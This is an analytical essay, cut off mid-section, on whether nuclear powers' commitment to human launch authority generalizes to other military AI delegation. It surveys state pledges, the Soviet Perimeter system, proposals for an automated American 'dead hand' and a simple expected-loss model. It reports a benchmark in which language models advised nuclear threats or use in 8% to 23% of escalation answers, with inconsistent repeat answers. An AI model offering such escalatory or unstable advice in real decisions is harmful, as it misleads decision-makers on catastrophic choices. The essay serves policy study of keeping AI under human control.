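# Whether nuclear launch restraint generalizes to delegating other military and state decisions to AI

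## What nuclear powers have kept in human hands, and what generalizing would mean

Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom, France, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel, which has never confirmed having them. In every arrangement known to outsiders, a national leader or a small group of leaders decides whether to use them, and the order then passes through a chain of people to the launch crews. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, an essay in the Texas National Security Review, nobody has seriously proposed letting a computer make that decision. Yet armed forces are adopting artificial intelligence in nearly everything else they do, and civil authorities are using it too. Nuclear restraint may be evidence that rival states can keep people in charge of these other decisions, but it may also depend on conditions that only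 nuclear weapons meet.

Launch authority is the right to order the use of nuclear weapons. In the United States and Russia, the president holds it. Delegation means giving a machine or a lower-ranking person the power to decide without further approval.

Specialists describe human control over an automated weapon in terms of a loop. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act on a target until a person approves. With a human on the loop, it acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, it acts and no one can stop it in time. The same air-defense battery can wait for the operator's approval, fire unless the operator objects, or fire faster than anyone could object. The boundary between the last two is unclear, since an operator with two seconds to object is nominally on the loop but has little real chance to intervene. The Arms Control Association's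 *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* traces "human in the loop" to a 2012 US Defense Department definition, which concerns an operator who selects and authorizes specific targets. Governments later applied the phrase to a head of state's decision to start a nuclear war, which is a different kind of act, and its meaning there is still unsettled.

A missile attack leaves very little time for that choice. Missiles in fixed silos are targets, so a leader who wants to fire them before they are destroyed must act after satellites and radars first report an attack and before the warheads arrive, which strategists call launch on warning. In that interval, officers have to check the sensors against one another, reach the leader, explain the options and send the order. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, puts the time available at "mere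 minutes". Each step that a machine speeds up gives the leader a little longer to think, and the fastest process would be one in which a machine handled every step, including the decision.

A second-strike force, meaning nuclear weapons that can survive an attack and be used to retaliate, relieves this pressure because a state that can still retaliate the next day gains little by doing so within minutes. The usual example is missile submarines hidden at sea.

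### What each state has promised

Nuclear powers kept launch decisions in human hands long before they promised to. In 2021 the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body, recommended that nuclear powers affirm that only humans can authorize the use of nuclear weapons. Chris McGuire worked for the commission and then at the White House. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a 2026 podcast conversation with Pranay Vaddi, a former senior arms-control official on the National Security Council, McGuire said that when he suggested such a statement in mid-2021, Pentagon officials found the idea weird and asked why anyone would hand the decision to a machine.

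According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), all of the nine nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea have since promised human control in some form. The Arms Control Association has collected the statements. France, the United Kingdom and the United States issued theirs jointly in *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), and India (2026) set out its position before the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. *Messages from Moscow* (strategicsimplicity, 2026) quotes an English version of Russia's statement. States wrote several of the texts for review conferences of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), where members assess how the treaty is working.

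| Date | State | Occasion | What stays with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | United Kingdom | Defence AI strategy | "human political control of our nuclear weapons", whatever AI the strategic systems use |
| July 2022 | United States, United Kingdom, France | Working paper for the NPT Review Conference | "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment" |
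| October 2022 | United States | Nuclear Posture Review | The same range of actions, for the president's decisions "to initiate and terminate" nuclear use |
| 2024 | Pakistan, with the three Western states | Blueprint for Action, from a summit on military AI in South Korea | The wording of July 2022 |
| November 2024 | United States, China | Meeting of Presidents Biden and Xi | "the decision to use nuclear weapons" |
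| February 2026 | India | Conference on Disarmament | "the decision to use nuclear weapons", which "would be taken by humans" |
| March 2026 | Russia | National report to the NPT Review Conference | "decisive human involvement and judgment in the field of nuclear weapons" |
| May 2026 | United States | National report to the NPT Review Conference | A human in the loop for "informing and executing" the president's decisions to begin or end nuclear use |

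These commitments differ in weight. In a separate reply to a UN General Assembly resolution, Pakistan supported human control as a principle and urged all nuclear-weapon states to endorse it, but outsiders can learn little from this about Pakistan's own command system. Vaddi would not call the Biden-Xi sentence an agreement, though he considers it a success that both governments included the same sentence in their accounts of a meeting. In a November 2025 white paper, China also called more broadly for human control over "all relevant weapons systems". In its report, which Oak (2026) dates to 2 March, Russia names the president as the person who decides on nuclear use and calls human control an "absolute constant"; strategicsimplicity knew of no earlier Russian statement like it.

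The nuclear powers have been more willing to make such promises in their own words than to accept them in texts written by others. In 2025 the General Assembly passed a resolution on the subject, sponsored by Mexico, over the opposition of Russia and the other nuclear-weapon states, according to strategicsimplicity. At the 2026 NPT conference, an early draft of the final document called for full human control at all times. *One Day To Go* (Elbahtimy, 2026) reports that the 21 May draft replaced this with a general reference to discussing emerging technologies. Russia alone had opposed the AI language in earlier drafts, according to InDepthNews, only weeks after making a similar promise in its own report.

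There is also little sign of follow-up. The Arms Control Association found in July 2026 that the states had no agreed definitions and no active talks on putting the principle into practice. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), updated in November, said it was unclear whether the United States and China had taken any steps in line with their 2024 statement.

The texts also differ in scope. Using a nuclear weapon involves three stages: people and machines gather warning and prepare options, a leader decides, and crews carry out the order. "Informing and executing" covers the first and third stages, while "the decision to use" covers only the second. A state could automate its warning assessment and launch sequence, leave a president to say yes or no, and still keep Biden and Xi's promise. It would break the July 2022 promise if it counted those steps as "critical",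 a word no government has defined. The American wording of May 2026 omits that word and requires a human in the loop for informing and executing, which could mean a person at every important step or one officer who reads the machine's summary.

### What the promises leave to machines

None of the pledges keeps AI out of nuclear command. McGuire calls the common belief that they do "profoundly wrong" and wants AI throughout nuclear command, control and communications, the network of sensors, links, procedures and people through which a leader learns of an attack and gives orders. He expects the largest gains in early warning and detection. Vaddi would also use AI to combine intelligence from many sources, which might give a president a few more minutes, and to recommend options. For example, software could flag that a target matters little to the political aim, or that an earlier strike has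 already destroyed it. The US Congress has encouraged the use of AI to combine sensor data and intelligence. In March 2025 the head of US Strategic Command, General Anthony Cotton, told senators that his command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making" while people kept the authority.

Shanahan, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, worries more about AI that enters nuclear decisions unnoticed. Writing in 2025, he saw no evidence that any nuclear state meant to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems, but he thought its arrival in neighboring systems almost certain. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 nuclear command systems, and far more ordinary sensors and networks feed into them or could. An image-recognition model built for conventional targeting, or a language model that helps staff analyze missions, can shape what a president believes about an enemy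 without the president knowing that AI was involved. AI can raise nuclear danger even with no link to nuclear command. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* gives the example of an AI authorized to attack satellites in a conventional war. If those satellites also serve the enemy's nuclear forces, the enemy may mistake the attack for the start of a nuclear strike.

The same essay describes a command chain in which the leader is "in the loop" only in name. Software processes the satellite and radar data, assesses the attack, and sends a confident recommendation to the leader, who decides. The leader has no other source of information to check it against, and people under stress tend to defer to machines anyway (automation bias).

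Such a recommendation may also be inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues gave 151 scenarios written by specialists to eight language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer versions have since replaced. Each model answered every prompt five times. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of their answers, depending on the model, and all five answers to the same prompt agreed only 43% of the time. The models had to pick from a short list of options, which is not how a staff would use them. The result still bears on the pledges, because most of them allow this kind of advice.

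The human role after the first order is equally unsettled. Vaddi imagines a president approving a broad attack option, and autonomous weapons already in the region then finding and striking the targets without further approval. No American nuclear delivery system works this way now. McGuire assumes that once nuclear weapons are flying, commanders will delegate and AI may make many decisions, perhaps including some about further nuclear use, "but not the initial one". Congress asked for more human control than that in its defense act for fiscal year 2025, which sets out the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's nuclear decisions. Vaddi takes this to mean that a regional commander with delegated authority would also have to be in the loop.

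### Template or outlier

The competitive-pressure argument is that rivalry forces states to hand decisions to machines because those that do not will lose. The nuclear case might answer it. Suppose one army's weapons wait for an operator and its enemy's do not. If waiting loses engagements, the slower army must copy the faster one or accept defeat, and since both can foresee this, neither has reason to wait for the other to begin. A mutual promise would serve both sides, but neither could check that the other was keeping it. Satellites that can count silos and submarines cannot see what a computer is doing, and *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* points out that even an inspector on the spot could be deceived about the purpose of a piece of code. The argument does not depend on anyone wanting the outcome, because a government with scruples about automated killing faces the same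 choice as one without them.

In its strongest form, the argument for delegation applies to every decision a machine can make faster than a person. Nuclear launch seems to be the exception, and how well it supports restraint elsewhere depends on what nuclear powers gave up to keep it in human hands.

The precedent is worth a great deal on the template reading. The nuclear powers faced enemies who could destroy them and had minutes to react, yet they left the decision to a person. They had the means to automate it, since, as Vaddi remarks, a state could have fed a war plan into a computer long ago, without AI. If rivals held back there, they should be able to hold back under milder pressure elsewhere. The spread of the pledge suggests a method, in which a few allies adopt the wording and adversaries follow. Three Western states made the pledge in 2022, China in 2024, and India and Russia in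 2026. In November 2026 Trump and Xi went beyond nuclear weapons and agreed that humans should be involved in military AI decisions, according to the US Treasury secretary in Lawder and Chiacu (2026), *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

On the outlier reading, states held back where they had little to lose by doing so. McGuire argues that the president's few minutes to decide will be very stressful, but that the American system can cope with them, even after a strike on the leadership, and that taking people out would add "substantial risk for minimal benefit". He thinks the benefit may be larger for Russia, which has the Soviet-built Perimeter system for retaliation. Within days of the Biden-Xi meeting, the Center for AI Policy's *Biden and Xi’s Statement on AI and Nuclear Is Just the Tip* (2024) argued that the nuclear promise was far easier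 to obtain than any limit on other autonomous weapons, because quicker reactions can be decisive on an ordinary battlefield and a state that gave up those weapons would lose that advantage.

McGuire firmly supports human control of the first use of nuclear weapons, but he too finds nothing "really clear" when asked what else must stay with people, because greater automation could bring dominance and the Pentagon is reluctant to bind itself. He thinks a flat rejection of fully autonomous weapons is probably not militarily viable. The only further limit he would accept for now is a ban on fully autonomous nuclear weapons, which still doesn't extend to other military decisions.

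The outlier reading has the better evidence on how much nuclear powers give up by keeping the launch decision in human hands. Officials who ask why anyone would automate that decision see no advantage in doing so. That could change if submarines become easier to find. McGuire doubts that planners can count on hiding them even for the next five to ten years, as AI gets better at picking faint signals out of noise, but Vaddi does not think this is close. If McGuire is right, second-strike forces will relieve less of the pressure to launch quickly, and waiting for a person to decide will be riskier. A pledge that survived those conditions would support the template reading much more strongly than anything since 2022.

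### Four causes and where they lead

"Substantial risk for minimal benefit" does not specify which feature of nuclear weapons explains the restraint on automating their launch. Four explanations recur. First, an error would be catastrophic and irreversible. Second, the decision is extremely rare, so reserving it for a person is little burden. Third, a nuclear taboo, the shared belief that using these weapons is illegitimate whatever the military gain, may also make automating them unthinkable. Fourth, there is no combat feedback, meaning evidence from real fighting about how well a system works, so nobody could show that a machine was fit for the task.

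We cannot tell from the nuclear record which of the four explains the restraint, because all of them are present in every case. Nine states hold the same kind of weapon, with the same stakes, rarity, taboo and lack of experience.

Counting the nine nuclear powers as nine separate cases also overstates the evidence, because their choices were not independent. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each state had an even chance of automating its launch decision. If they chose independently, all nine would hold back only once in 512 times, so their shared restraint would need a common explanation. If eight of them simply followed the first, the chance would be one in two, and the record would be about as informative as a single coin toss. The truth lies somewhere between. The nuclear powers watched one another closely, three of them wrote their pledge together, Pakistan signed up to the same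 words, and the United States spent about two years seeking China's agreement to a sentence on human control. Secrecy weakens the evidence further, since outsiders do not know how any particular state uses AI in nuclear command. The record still provides one example of rivals leaving a decision with people when they could have automated it. If automating it would have brought them some advantage, that example is enough to refute the claim that rivalry always forces delegation.

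Other decisions supply the variation that nuclear weapons lack, because there the four causes come apart.

| If restraint comes from | People should keep the decision | Machines should get the decision |
|---|---|---|
| The cost of error | Wherever a mistake is catastrophic, whatever the weapon | Where mistakes are small or reparable |
| Rarity | Wherever such decisions are few | Where they come by the hundred or the thousand |
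| The nuclear taboo | Only where the weapon is nuclear | Everywhere else, including the start of a conventional war |
| The lack of combat feedback | Wherever nobody can try the system in earnest | Where regular fighting shows what works |

A decision to begin a conventional war is rare and can be catastrophic, but it is not nuclear. If leaders guard it as closely as the launch order, the nuclear taboo cannot be the whole explanation for their restraint. In air defense, the cost of error is a reason to expect human control, because a battery that mistakes an airliner for a missile kills everyone on board. But a crew under heavy attack faces many decisions within minutes, and armies have feedback from using such systems in real wars, which are both reasons to expect delegation. Electronic warfare, the contest to jam and protect radio and radar signals, involves frequent decisions, mostly small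 errors and constant trial, so firm human control would be surprising under any of the four explanations. Targeting and civil administration are harder to place, because a mistake that is small for the state can be fatal or ruinous for the person it affects.

Even these comparisons will not separate the causes completely. Rare decisions also tend to be the ones that nobody can practice under real conditions. Two causes may also work only in combination. For example, high stakes may keep a person in charge only while the decisions are few enough for a person to make.

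## How catastrophic and irreversible error changes the case for delegating

McGuire's phrase "substantial risk for minimal benefit" compares risk with benefit, and a simple model shows what goes into each. Nobody knows the true values, so the numbers below only illustrate which values matter.

Suppose that an alarm reports an attack, and that either a person or a machine decides whether to respond. Let p be the chance that the alarm is real. If it is, the response may still come too late or never. This is a missed attack, which happens at rate m and causes a loss L_M. If the alarm is false, the mistake is to respond at all, which happens at rate f and causes a loss L_F. A subscript h marks the human's error rates and a subscript m the machine's. With a person deciding, the average loss per alarm is p × m_h × L_M + (1 − p) × f_h × L_F. The machine's average loss has the same form, with m_m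 and f_m. Delegation pays when the machine's loss is the smaller of the two, which rearranges to:

p(m_h − m_m)L_M > (1 − p)(f_m − f_h)L_F

The left side is the gain from catching more real attacks, and the right side is the loss from responding to more false alarms. The table applies the formula to a warning of nuclear attack and to a warship under missile attack. In each column, a loss of 1 is the worst outcome (an accidental nuclear war or losing the ship), so the columns use different scales.

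| | Nuclear warning | Warship under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the alarm is real (p) | 0.001 | 0.95 |
| Extra share of real attacks that the person misses (m_h − m_m) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Loss from acting too late (L_M) | 0.1 | 1 |
| Extra share of false alarms on which the machine acts (f_m − f_h) | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| Loss from acting on a false alarm (L_F) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Gain from delegating | 0.00005 | 0.475 |
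| Cost of delegating | about 0.001 | 0.00125 |

In the nuclear case the person should keep the decision, because the expected harm from delegating is about twenty times the expected benefit. Few alarms are real, and the loss from a late response is only a tenth of the loss from an accidental war, since a second-strike force can still retaliate. The loss from a late response, L_M, excludes the damage that the attack does whether or not the response is on time. Delegating would do no net harm only if the machine launched on no more than about one extra false alarm in 20,000. At the table's rate of one in 1,000, the chance of an accidental war over a hundred false alarms would be almost 10%.

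The warship should delegate because most alarms during an attack are real and a slow crew may lose the ship. The machine in this example makes fifty times as many extra mistakes per false alarm as the nuclear one, and each may bring down a friendly or civilian aircraft. Even so, the benefit of delegating is 380 times the harm. Delegating would still do more good than harm if the machine fired on every false alarm and the crew it replaced never did.

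High stakes alone therefore do not favor leaving the decision to people. Multiplying both losses in either column by a thousand would not change the answer, because only their ratio matters. The chance that the alarm is real matters just as much. If the rest of the table stays the same, the nuclear case starts to favor the machine once about one alarm in fifty is real, which a leader might believe in a severe crisis. The warship case switches to favoring the crew when fewer than about one alarm in twenty is real, as might happen on a peacetime patrol under a busy air route.

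The model can also support delegation. If the machine made fewer false launches than a person and missed no more attacks, the right side of the formula would be negative, and delegation would be the better choice however terrible the losses were. The worse an accidental war would be, the stronger the case for the machine would become. Restraint based on the harm from error therefore also requires believing that the machine's error rate is doubtful and that delay does little harm.

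There are good reasons for the doubt, although establishing the error rate is a separate problem. Hruby and Miller (2021), in *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, warn that machine-learning systems can fail badly in situations outside their training. An enemy can also create such situations deliberately. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* makes resistance to manipulated inputs a condition for trusting AI with nuclear decisions, and notes that this has proved very hard to achieve. An average error rate is a poor guide here, because a machine that errs by chance once in 100,000 alarms could err every time an opponent feeds it an input known to fool it.

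People have sometimes caught sensor errors. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that several American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction because the number was suspiciously low and the radars showed nothing, as Depp and Scharre recount in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2024). According to *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), officers at some American command centers watched two sets of displays, one with direct data from some of the sensors and one with an analysis of all the data by NORAD, the North American warning command. A disagreement between the two could make the officers wary.

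These cases are weaker evidence for human judgment than they look. A programmer could write rules that apply both of Petrov's reasons and compare the two displays. It is harder to anticipate every check that a future alarm will require. An officer can improvise a check that nobody anticipated, but may also fail to, and the famous cases are the ones where somebody got it right.

### Irreversibility and the value of waiting

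The formula compares two ways of responding immediately and leaves out the option of waiting for better information. Suppose waiting always reveals whether the alarm is real, but makes the response late if it is. Acting immediately then has the lower expected loss only if p × L_M > (1 − p) × L_F, or equivalently, p > L_F/(L_F + L_M). With the nuclear losses in the table, a leader would have to be about 91% sure of an attack before launching. With the warship's losses, the captain should fire at anything more than one-third likely to be a missile.

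A leader who waits can still launch an hour later if enough weapons survive, but no one can call back a ballistic missile. A warship's crew deciding whether to fire on an approaching aircraft can make an irreversible mistake either way, because waiting could lose the ship and firing could destroy an airliner. Irreversibility is a reason to wait only when waiting leaves most options open, which is true of nuclear weapons because a second-strike force can survive an attack.

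Hruby and Miller describe a procedure proposed by retired US Admiral James Winnefeld that makes use of this. While missiles appeared to be in flight, the president would decide what the forces should do if nuclear explosions followed and killed him or her. The forces would carry out that decision only after several hours had passed and they had confirmed multiple explosions. By then the alarm would almost certainly be real. The president would still decide within minutes, but a false alarm would no longer lead to a launch.

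Launching a nuclear missile commits a state to a strike, but a state could send a nuclear-armed drone bomber on patrol and bring it back. Depp and Scharre still want the United States to rule out such aircraft, because recalling one depends on a radio link and the automation aboard. In 2017 a small US Army drone lost contact with its operators in southern Arizona and flew more than 600 miles to Denver, and in 2011 Iran obtained a secret American stealth drone. Russia is developing Poseidon, an uncrewed nuclear-armed underwater vehicle that could in principle go on patrol. Hruby and Miller think it would more likely travel to a detonation point chosen before launch, which would make sending it as final as firing a missile.

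### Giving up control to make a threat believable

A machine's indifference to consequences may be an advantage in deterrence, although both the model and the case for waiting treat it as a defect. A threat to use nuclear weapons against a state that can retaliate is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be suicidal. The strategist Thomas Schelling argued that a state can still exploit the danger by making a "threat that leaves something to chance". *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) retells his example of two climbers roped together. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, since both would die. But one can move closer to the edge, making a slip more likely, and the other may give in to end the danger.

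Automation takes this further because a computer will not reconsider when the moment comes. In the game of chicken, where two drivers race toward each other and the first to swerve loses, a driver can win by visibly throwing the steering wheel out of the car. A leader who hands the launch decision to a computer does something similar. Being believed adds a gain to the left side of the formula. With the nuclear numbers in the table, the gain per alarm would have to equal only about a thousandth of the harm of an accidental war to tip the balance toward delegation.

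Experiments can at least partly test whether automated threats are more convincing. In *Delegating Destruction*, the published version of the same research, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) asked people in Britain to imagine that Russia invades Estonia in 2030. President Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets, in Britain or elsewhere in Europe, if the alliance uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia. In one version Putin decides whether to launch, while in the other an AI system will launch automatically if Russia's early-warning sensors detect a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. In both, British and American intelligence have confirmed the arrangement.

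The first study, in September 2023, had 800 participants from the British public. Those who read about the automated threat put the chance of Russia using nuclear weapons if NATO crossed the line 12.3 percentage points higher than those who read about Putin deciding. They were also more likely to strongly oppose NATO crossing it (20%, against 10.9% in the other group). Automation did not make them significantly more favorable to military spending, so it did Russia little extra political harm. It raised their estimate of the chance of an accidental launch by more than 13 percentage points. This fear helps the state making the threat, because it gives the other side another reason to back down, but that state would also face the risk of an accident.

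The second study, in February 2024, repeated the test on about 1,060 people with milder wording, dropping the sentences that explicitly said whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision. Participants still found the automated threat more believable. Its effect on their willingness to cross the line was in the same direction as before but was no longer statistically significant.

In October 2024 Schwartz and Horowitz presented both versions of the threat to 117 members of the British Parliament. The MPs put the chance of Russian nuclear use at roughly 39% in both, yet they were about nine percentage points less likely to support crossing the line when the threat was automated. This result fits poorly with the theory that automation works by making the threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was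 in charge, or may have thought a retreat would be easier to justify to voters. Both explanations are plausible, but the study did not test them.

The experiments also gave automation an advantage it would rarely have in a real crisis, because participants were told as fact that the system existed and was switched on. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) acknowledge in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that proving this to an enemy would be very difficult. No government would hand over the source code, and any government could gain by bluffing. They call the effects "meaningful but modest" and advise NATO countries against automating their own launch decisions. On this evidence, nuclear powers that keep a person in charge may be giving up some coercive power, which counts a little in favor of the template reading. But the sacrifice is small and uncertain, and a government could try to get the same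 benefit by bluffing.

### Perimeter

The Soviet system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, is the closest any state is known to have come to automating a nuclear launch. It was meant to guarantee retaliation if an American strike killed the Soviet leadership. The Soviet Union put it into service in 1985, according to a 2012 West Hawaii Today column about Valery Yarynich, the colonel who perfected it, or in 1986, according to Hruby and Miller.

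In *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, Blair (1993) pieced together how the Soviet launch system worked, using interviews with American officials and with Russians who had designed and operated it. In a crisis, the Soviet general staff would activate the system by sending part of the missile unlock codes to a special radio station near Moscow. Sensors would then monitor for nuclear explosions, while other devices checked whether the general staff was still in contact. If there were explosions and contact was lost, the station would put together a launch order and transmit it to communications rockets as far as 600 miles away. These rockets would fly over the missile fields for half an hour, broadcasting the order to the missiles below, which could fire without any action by their own crews. On 13 November 1984, American intelligence watched a test in which a rocket launched from Kapustin Yar passed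 the order to a missile in Kazakhstan, which took off 40 minutes after the rocket.

Accounts differ on how much the system left to people. Blair described a small team that had only "certain mechanical procedures" to carry out. Hruby and Miller, who had access to later Russian publications, describe a larger human role. They write that the system passed launch authority to duty officers in an underground bunker unless someone deactivated it within a set time, and that those officers could then launch the communications rockets. The blog Sovietologist quotes Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, as saying that the Soviet Union never built a fully automatic version. The later accounts are probably right that a person had to take the last step, but it's unclear how free that person was to refuse. An officer in a sealed bunker, whose instruments indicated nuclear explosions and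 whose superiors did not answer, would have had orders for this situation and almost no way to check whether it was real.

Perimeter fits the model well. It responded only to explosions on Soviet soil, so its alarms were much more likely to be real than a satellite's report of distant launches. It also came into play only when the usual decision-makers could no longer act, so without it the rate of missed attacks would have been close to 100%. This is as strong as the case for fully automating nuclear weapons gets, yet the designers apparently still kept a duty officer. The risk researcher Anthony Barrett, cited by Hruby and Miller, suggests that even this system might mistake a meteorite strike for a nuclear explosion, or react to a terrorist attack that cut the communication lines. A study by the research institute RAND treats a false indication by Perimeter as one of three main paths to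 an inadvertent nuclear war.

The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret from the Americans, though it would have told them about the system if the purpose had been to make its threats more believable. Isegoria's *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine*, a blog post that quotes a 2009 Wired article, reports that Yarynich and another Soviet insider, Zheleznyakov, said the system was meant to restrain the Soviet Union's own leaders. Leaders who know that retaliation is certain have less reason to rush a launch on a doubtful warning. In the model's terms, Perimeter reduced the loss from acting too late and so made it safer to leave the first decision with a person. This is the recollection of people who worked on the system and had reason to present it favorably, but it explains the secrecy, which Schelling's logic cannot.

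The United States faced the same danger and relied more on people. Its presidents used predelegation, which gives military commanders authority in advance to use nuclear weapons in stated circumstances. Blair (2014) writes that successive presidents gave this authority to senior and mid-ranking generals and admirals, while Soviet leaders found the idea intolerable because their political system kept all control at the top. McGuire gives a similar explanation in ChinaTalk, writing that Russia has its system because Moscow does not trust its officers to carry out a launch order, and that the United States has no such system because Washington trusts its officers to do so. How far a state automates retaliation may therefore depend less on how much harm an error would do than on whether its leaders trust machines more than their subordinates.

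Perimeter still seems to be in service. Viktor Yesin, a former commander of Russia's missile forces, said in an interview translated by the blog Russian Defense Policy that the system works and has even been improved. He added that it could launch only what was left after the enemy's first strike.

### A proposal for an American dead hand

Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a Dead Hand*, argued that the United States may need to go further than the Soviet Union did because the time available to respond to an attack is shrinking. Soviet bombers in the 1950s would have taken hours to arrive. Land-based missiles cut this to about 30 minutes and submarine missiles to about 15, and a hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at more than five times the speed of sound, might cut it to six. They feared that a president would soon be unable to learn of an attack, choose a response and give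 the order in time.

In Lowther and McGiffin's scheme, the president would decide in advance which response should follow which kind of attack. An AI system would then detect the attack, select the matching response and direct the forces. The Soviet Perimeter system stayed passive until nuclear weapons had exploded, but this system would act on its own assessment of missiles still in the air. It would therefore rely on warnings alone, where false alarms do the most damage. Lowther and McGiffin admitted that AI fails often and that nobody can train it on repeated nuclear wars the way programmers train a machine on repeated games of Go. They wrote that they mainly wanted shrinking decision time to be taken seriously, whichever solution the country chose.

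The model can count against the proposal even if we accept nearly all of its supporters' assumptions. Suppose that a president would always respond too late, that the machine never would, and that responding too late is as bad as an accidental war. If one alarm in 1,000 is real, delegating is justified only if the machine adds no more than about one false launch per 1,000 false alarms. That limit is twenty times as lenient as the earlier one, but the country's survival would depend on the machine meeting it.

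Lowther and McGiffin also discussed three alternatives. The United States could strike first when intelligence showed that an attack was coming, place missiles close to its rivals so that they too had little time and a reason to negotiate, or build forces that survive a first strike, for instance by moving land-based missiles around on roads and railways. Survivable forces reduce the loss from acting late, which is the reason for automating, without adding false launches. Depp and Scharre prefer them for much the same reason. Among Lowther and McGiffin's objections are the cost and the American deaths that the country would have to accept before responding. These objections are real, but an automated launch would not prevent those deaths either unless it deterred the attack.

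A reply in War on the Rocks called the idea "a recipe for disaster". Lowther (2019) conceded in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* that most of the interest had been critical and that he and McGiffin had chosen a provocative title to attract readers. The Pentagon shows no sign of following the advice. Scharre and Depp (2026) report in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that the Pentagon is giving AI in nuclear operations lower priority than AI for planning, intelligence analysis and office work.

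### Comparable stakes without a nuclear launch

If the restraint is explained by how severe an error could be, states should also be reluctant to delegate any other decision that could end as badly. Releasing a contagious pathogen would be such a decision, since no one can recall an infection once it spreads. But biological weapons provide almost no evidence about delegation, because an international treaty has banned them since 1975 and a state that kept them in secret would be unlikely to publish who may order their use.

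American missile defense provides better evidence. In the 1980s, while the Reagan administration was developing its Strategic Defense Initiative against Soviet missiles, Congress passed a law requiring an "affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority" for such systems. Depp and Scharre see the law as a blueprint for one on nuclear launches. An interceptor fired by mistake would usually do far less harm than a nuclear missile, and speed matters more in shooting down missiles than in retaliating. Congress therefore required a human decision where the model gives weaker reasons for one. But it gave up little at the time, because the system was still in development.

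The US Air Force plans to be able to fly its new B-21 bomber without a crew, but only on non-nuclear missions. The aircraft, its sensors and its software are the same on both kinds of mission, so the crew requirement for nuclear missions must be due to the weapons it carries. The greater harm from a nuclear error could explain the requirement, but so could a nuclear taboo.

Attacks on an opponent's nuclear command system are a harder test. They can be entirely non-nuclear, yet the enemy may take them for the start of a nuclear strike, as it may with an attack on its satellites. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer ran a series of war games, summarized by Schwartz and Horowitz, with military officers, officials and academics from around the world. Many players who could hack the other side's nuclear command system did so in a tense crisis. In one scenario, between 11% and 21% of the groups with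 this ability went on to launch a nuclear attack. People made all of these choices, so the games measured willingness to attack, not willingness to delegate. But they do suggest that decision-makers treat hacking a nuclear command system much more lightly than a launch, and people seldom insist on making a decision themselves when they don't consider it momentous.

Some weapons may also require delegation. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli cyberattack on Iran's Natanz nuclear plant, reached machines with no internet connection, where code must operate largely unsupervised. The autonomous weapons that Vaddi imagines waiting in the region could be conventional. If they destroyed an enemy's mobile nuclear launchers, the United States would no longer have to reserve nuclear warheads for those targets. Jordan Schneider, the host of ChinaTalk, sees a "very strong competitive logic" in letting a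 fleet of drones find and shoot every launcher in a country. The enemy might find losing its launchers to drones as alarming as losing them to warheads, but none of the nuclear pledges would stop a state from delegating such an attack to software.

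## Why one rare decision is cheap to keep and thousands are not

A state can prepare thoroughly for a launch decision because it is only one decision. The state has to provide one leader with advisers, secure communications and successors, keep that leader reachable, and train crews to carry out a single kind of order. In ChinaTalk, McGuire calls the cost of leaving the first nuclear decision with the president "relatively minimal", and his case against removing people depends partly on that claim.

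Keeping people in the nuclear launch decision requires few staff. Filling one post day and night takes 168 hours of work a week, or a little over four people on 40-hour weeks. If the chain from the radar screens to the leader had a hypothetical hundred such posts, 420 people could fill them, and the American armed forces have more than a million. Little is lost while the missiles wait for a human decision, because they have no other use in the meantime.

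The same arrangement would be unsustainable if launch decisions came every hour. If rarity explains nuclear restraint, we would expect people to lose control of other decisions as those decisions become more numerous.

### The arithmetic of attention

Suppose, again for illustration, that an air campaign produces 1,000 targets a day. If officers spend 30 minutes on each, checking where the information came from, how old it is and who else may be in the building, the work takes 500 hours, or about 63 people on eight-hour shifts. At 20 seconds each, one officer can finish in under six hours. Both methods keep a human in the loop, but in 20 seconds an officer can do little more than glance at a name and a picture.

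Sixty-three officers are not many for an army fighting a large air war, so a state that cares about careful review can usually assign enough officers, even for a long list. Extra staff help much less against a deadline. If 40 missiles arrive within a minute, one operator has 1.5 seconds for each. Forty operators could take one missile apiece, but each would still have only until that missile arrived, and they would have to agree on who fires which interceptor.

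Extra staff do not help if one particular person must make the decision. A president who spent five minutes on each of the 1,000 targets would need 83 hours to approve a single day's list. As the number of decisions rises, leaders therefore tend to delegate them to subordinates well before they delegate them to machines. Cases in which leaders delegated to other people can test the first step but not the second.

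### Nuclear weapons when they were many

In the 1950s and early 1960s the United States had large numbers of nuclear weapons, many of them small and meant for quick use. They included the Nike Hercules, a missile for shooting down aircraft, and the Davy Crockett, which infantry could fire near the front line. Presidential control was looser then, as we would expect if rarity protects it.

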